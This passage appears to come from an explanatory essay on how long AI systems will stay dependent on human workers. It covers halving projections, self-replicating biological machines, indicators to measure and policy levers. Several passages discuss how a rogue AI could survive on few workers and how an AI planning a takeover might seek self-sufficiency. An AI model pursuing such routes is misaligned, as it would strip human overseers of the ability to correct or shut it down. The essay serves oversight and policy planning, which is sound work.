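The projection can give Cotra's date or Lee's, depending on which row is used. Humanoids have the fastest trend, but it started from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want them for research or publicity, not useful work. Robotic arms have the slowest trend because their market is old, though it also grew quickly when China built up its factories. A doubling trend also ends when manufacturers run out of gears or customers, and the curve doesn't show when that will happen.

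The number of workers can be projected the same way. Suppose AI needs 30 million people today and the number halves repeatedly. After 15 halvings it falls below 1,000:

30,000,000 ÷ 2¹⁵ ≈ 916

At one halving a year, that takes until the early 2040s. Reaching zero would take about ten more halvings, and Lee's example of the mine in Chile is a reason to expect those to be the slowest.

The number of workers could also rise before it falls. If automation halved the labour needed per chip every year while the industry doubled in size, AI would still employ 30 million people. It would look as dependent as ever, although half of them could leave and the rest could still sustain AI at its former size. A rogue AI might operate with far fewer copies of itself, so the total workforce is a poor guide to the smallest workforce it could survive on. Neither calculation allows for an invention that suddenly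 removes a whole class of jobs.

### Machines that grow

An AI might not need robot factories if it could design new organisms or microscopic machines that copy themselves. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in a laboratory until they produce something small, partly biological and able to replicate. Eventually AI might run inside bacteria-like machines built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She does not think anyone can confidently give this a very low probability.

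Living things show that fast self-replication is possible. Kokotajlo points out that grass can double in a few weeks and algae in a few hours, using mostly sunlight and water. In a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader proposed machines modelled on fruit flies, whose total mass can double every one to three days. These machines would not need a worldwide supply chain. Swarms of them might multiply and then merge into larger biological robots, which would build ordinary mines and factories.

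Fast-replicating organisms would still need food. One gram of flies that doubled every two days would weigh more than a billion tonnes after 100 days, so flies run out of food long before then. A bigger gap in the argument is that organisms such as grass only make more of themselves. Nobody knows how to make an organism that replicates like algae, follows instructions and also builds computers, and the examples from nature don't show that an AI could work out how to do it quickly.

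Lee suspects that machines able to heal and work like a body would need a wholly different kind of technology, which might take decades to develop, though he does not claim they are impossible. He compares the problem with flight, where engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in some ways but still cannot build one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra gives more weight to the possibility that a system much smarter than any person would develop the technology Lee describes sooner.

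There is very little evidence on this disagreement because no one has seen such a system try. An AI taking this route would probably depend on people at first to do the laboratory work. But counting robots or automated factories would not reveal the route in advance.

### What to measure

Cotra and Lee agree on many of the signs to watch in robotics, but Lee pays most attention to humanoids. If robotics advanced quickly but companies mostly bought specialised machines, he would conclude that people were still doing the awkward last 1% of the work. Cotra would also count specialised machines as progress, as long as people were doing less and less of the work in the AI production stack.

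| What to measure | A sign that dependence is shrinking | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Work that people do at chip factories, mines and power plants | Machines take over repairs as well as routine jobs | A site may still need one person on call |
| People still needed to keep AI running | The number falls from millions to thousands | Nobody has measured it yet |
| Price, output and repair record of humanoids | Businesses reorder them for ordinary work | Research and publicity purchases inflate sales |
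| Quality of robot hands | Robots handle small, awkward parts without help | Better software may get by with crude hands |
| Output of precision gears | Supply grows well beyond 500,000 humanoids' worth | Wheeled robots and drones are less affected |
| AI research with no people involved | Agents keep making progress for months | AI could still need people for power and chips |

The most direct test of whether a site still needs people would be to run it without them. A chip factory that ran for a month with nobody entering, and kept running through a breakdown, would be better evidence than many videos of robots. An AI company could similarly have its researchers stop helping its AI agents for a few weeks and see whether the agents made any progress, though it would have to watch them closely. Cotra adds that an AI planning a takeover might try to make itself more self-sufficient, which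 investigators could look for.

### Choices that could slow it

Governments could deliberately prolong the dependence. They might require permission before a power plant or chip factory could run without staff, or limit how many general-purpose robots one company could control. Few companies make EUV machines or precision gears, so officials could notice a sudden rise in orders. Utilities could keep trained crews and manual controls, which would also make an emergency shutdown of AI less harmful.

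Binder doubts that such rules could hold everywhere. A state that banned the robots would lose the factories to its neighbours, and a country that allowed them might soon be vastly richer and better armed. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a way to avoid this problem, which the AI Futures Project recommends but does not expect to happen, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence by ten years.

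Even a worldwide agreement to preserve AI's dependence on people would have to keep them in jobs that production can't continue without. A law that put ten technicians in every automated chip factory would save those jobs, but AI would still depend on the technicians only if production stopped when they walked out.
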